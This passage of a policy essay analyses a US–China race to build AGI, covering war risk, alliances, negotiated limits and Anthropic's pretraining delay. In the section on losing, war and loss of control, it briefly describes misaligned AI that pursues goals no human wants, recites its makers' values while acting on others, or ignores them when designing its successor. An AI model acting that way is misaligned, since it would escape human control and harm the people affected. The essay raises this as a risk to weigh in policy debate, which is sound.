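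China seems to want very capable AI, but it hasn't visibly decided to put speed ahead of caution to get it first. Its leaders could change their minds quickly, especially now that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic project after seeing what American bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Chinese leaders might well react the same way to an all-out American AI programme. Mateusz adds that if AI can't give either country a decisive advantage, they could end up in a stand-off like the nuclear one of the Cold War, with more dangerous weapons and no benefit from having raced.

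### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers for a country that starts a race: it might lose, it might cause a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. American advocates of racing tend to overlook the first. At most one country can win, and an American programme that provoked China into racing could lower the United States' chance of being first. The added chance in the inequality would then be negative, and racing would make no sense even if it were perfectly safe.

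A race could cause a war in several ways. Governments might let AI make more military decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI would also be harder to count than missiles, so both sides could believe they were stronger and expect to win. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, which gives the United States and China another reason to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would attack a nuclear power just for running data centres, but they think one might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

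Nuclear deterrence limits how much a country can lose by coming second, but a race could weaken deterrence. This is a particular problem for a government that races for values alone. To avoid a world in which China has some limited influence, it might increase the chance of a nuclear war, which would be far worse.

Loss of control would defeat the purpose of racing more directly. A misaligned AGI wouldn't have American or Chinese values. It might pursue goals that no human wants, and it could do enormous harm without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared us to ants on the site of a hydroelectric dam, where the engineers flood the anthill even though they have nothing against ants. Democratic principles in an AI's training documents wouldn't help if the AI learned to recite them but acted on other goals.

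Some philosophers hope that a superintelligent AI would work out the right values for itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that an AI that knew what was right might still not do it. Even if the AI did find and follow the right values, that would be a poor reason to race, since it would hardly matter which country had built it.

Less severe misalignment would reduce the winner's influence without causing a catastrophe. An AI might follow its makers' values when answering political questions but ignore them when managing a company or designing its successor. Racing also makes these failures more likely. So a country that races to increase its chance of winning may also reduce the influence it would gain by winning, perhaps enough to cancel the benefit.

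### The advocates' best replies

The most serious reply is that someone else may race anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that fears a catastrophe can pause because it is well ahead, while its rival sees a chance to overtake it and keeps racing, an outcome they call "subversion". This can happen even if both states are equally afraid of a catastrophe and equally eager for the prize, because the leader will probably win even if it pauses, while the rival has little chance unless it races. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause.

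If the rival will race regardless, much of the risk exists whatever we do, and a more careful winner could reduce it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) makes this argument about companies, saying it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone if it has about an 80 percent chance of developing AI safely at speed and anyone else has about 60 percent. If two countries had the same odds, raising the more careful one's chance of being first by 20 percentage points would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 points (0.2 × 0.2). Racing would then be worthwhile if the extra speed added less than 4 points of risk, even if the winner had no lasting influence on anyone's values.

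This is a good argument, but it's about safety rather than political values. It also depends on how careful each side would be during a race, which is hard to know in advance, and each side may believe that it is the more careful one. If the United States and China each give themselves an 80 percent chance of developing AGI safely and the other 60 percent, both will race, even though at least one of them must be wrong about which is safer.

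A country that fears a determined rival can also try to stop that rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might give states more time, but they aren't sure it is wise. If AI projects became too secure for cyberattacks, a government could sabotage them only with missiles, which it might fire at the wrong data centre. Better algorithms would also eventually let developers do without the large data centres that are easiest to attack.

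Another reply is that early choices may be irreversible, so a short lead could affect the very long-term future. This is the best reason to assign a high number to duration, which raises the acceptable risk in the table above from 0.3 to 2.9 points without any increase in the winner's share. That alone doesn't justify adding 15 points of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention a danger that MacAskill calls "mistopia", in which people avoid every other catastrophe but carelessly lock in values that leave the world permanently worse than it could have been. This danger is a reason to slow down before making permanent choices.

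Leading companies may also set safer norms. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safe practice, other companies notice that it attracts talented people, and they copy it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He thinks a leading company has more of this influence, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

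In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He considers that a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also notes that, as Amodei concedes, a company can set an example from second place. The mechanism probably works less well between countries. American companies compete for many of the same employees and customers, but a Chinese engineer who turns down a job at DeepSeek is unlikely to join Anthropic instead.

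Gan gives another reason for doubt. In the model, when one company slows to the pace of a common limit, its competitors slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than if all of them accepted the limit. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan expects that the audits could make development safer but that the accord won't slow the race, since each company would still gain as much from going faster.

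### Other ways to gain the same influence

A country can increase its influence without racing to build AGI first. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of being first and an expected 30 percent share of influence if it is. Racing might raise its chance to 80 percent, while getting more people to use its AI might raise its share to 40 percent. Either would increase its expected influence by the same amount (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06). But it could win more users by selling cheaper models, supporting more languages and helping other countries build data centres. These would add much less risk of catastrophe than putting speed ahead of caution.

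A country that comes second can also gain influence if its models are more widely adopted, as China already does with its open-weight models. This approach has problems, because customers can change a model's values, a government may use the model for surveillance, and profits from foreign sales could pay for faster development. But a country that reaches AGI first will have the same problems, and will still have to find customers.

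Alliances can increase both the share of influence and the chance of being first. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together control much of what anyone needs to make advanced chips, so they can slow a rival down without speeding up themselves. Allies could also adopt the same safety rules and buy one another's AI, which would create a large market for AI that follows those rules. According to Mowshowitz, when people say that China makes caution impossible, Amodei answers roughly that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

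Restraining a rival is still a competitive policy, and it could convince China's leaders that they are in a race. Export controls would be easier to combine with negotiations if the United States said what China could do to get them relaxed. An alliance also has to give its members a say, because allies have less reason to take part if they expect the United States to build AGI alone and then tell them the rules.

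Negotiated rules offer less influence over a rival's values but could greatly reduce the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states agree on what safe development requires and ensure that violations leave a country worse off than compliance, for example through severe economic sanctions. They admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to deter a country that expects to dominate the world. If nuclear deterrence rules out domination, a country gains less by cheating, and ordinary sanctions might be enough to deter it.

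Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if other agreements fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of AI. They compare it to the sharing of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States told the Soviet Union about them during the Cold War because it was safer if both sides had them. A country that discovered a reliable way to align AI would have the same reason to share it. The United States and China have already taken a small step by agreeing in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

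Such cooperation wouldn't make China more democratic, but racing probably wouldn't either. The countries that write the first shared tests and definitions may influence how the world handles AI for decades.

### Slowing down while ahead

A leader can also use its lead to be careful. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates how much extra time this could provide at different levels of political support. Strong international cooperation might allow about ten years for safety work. The US government acting mostly alone might secure one to three years, and a leading company might have two to nine months.

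Amodei argued in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he thinks today's models are worth studying closely. He wrote that companies could have that time without giving up the American lead if they coordinated.

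Lifland (2026) is less optimistic in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and supplied Gan's 75 percent figure. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need China's agreement. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China they are serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

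This plan allows for the possibility of a determined rival but makes racing the last resort. It depends on recognizing when negotiations have failed. Advocates of racing would probably conclude quickly that talks had failed, while opponents might never accept it. The pause would also use up some of the lead that the United States would need if it had to resume racing.

Anthropic tested how much a leading company can slow down by itself. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

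Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be between a ninth and a quarter of that lead over China. But Anthropic didn't stop its other research, and Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. He thinks his group's model underestimates the effect a little.

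The delay probably has almost no effect on whether an American company builds AGI first, because other American companies are close behind Anthropic and didn't have to stop. Better security could also protect the lead by preventing theft. But if the delay postpones AGI by only a few days, it gives the world only a few more days to prepare. Its main benefit may be whatever Anthropic's engineers fix in those six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway.

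Anthropic is trying another measure that could matter more. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. This directly slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development. Lifland estimates that if this waiting period applied throughout that process, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five.

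A five-month rule would use up most of a six-month lead, so it would be hard to sustain if China ignored it. The 14-day wait would use up much less. American companies could still sell their models abroad during either period, because the proposal restricts only what the models may be used for inside the laboratory.
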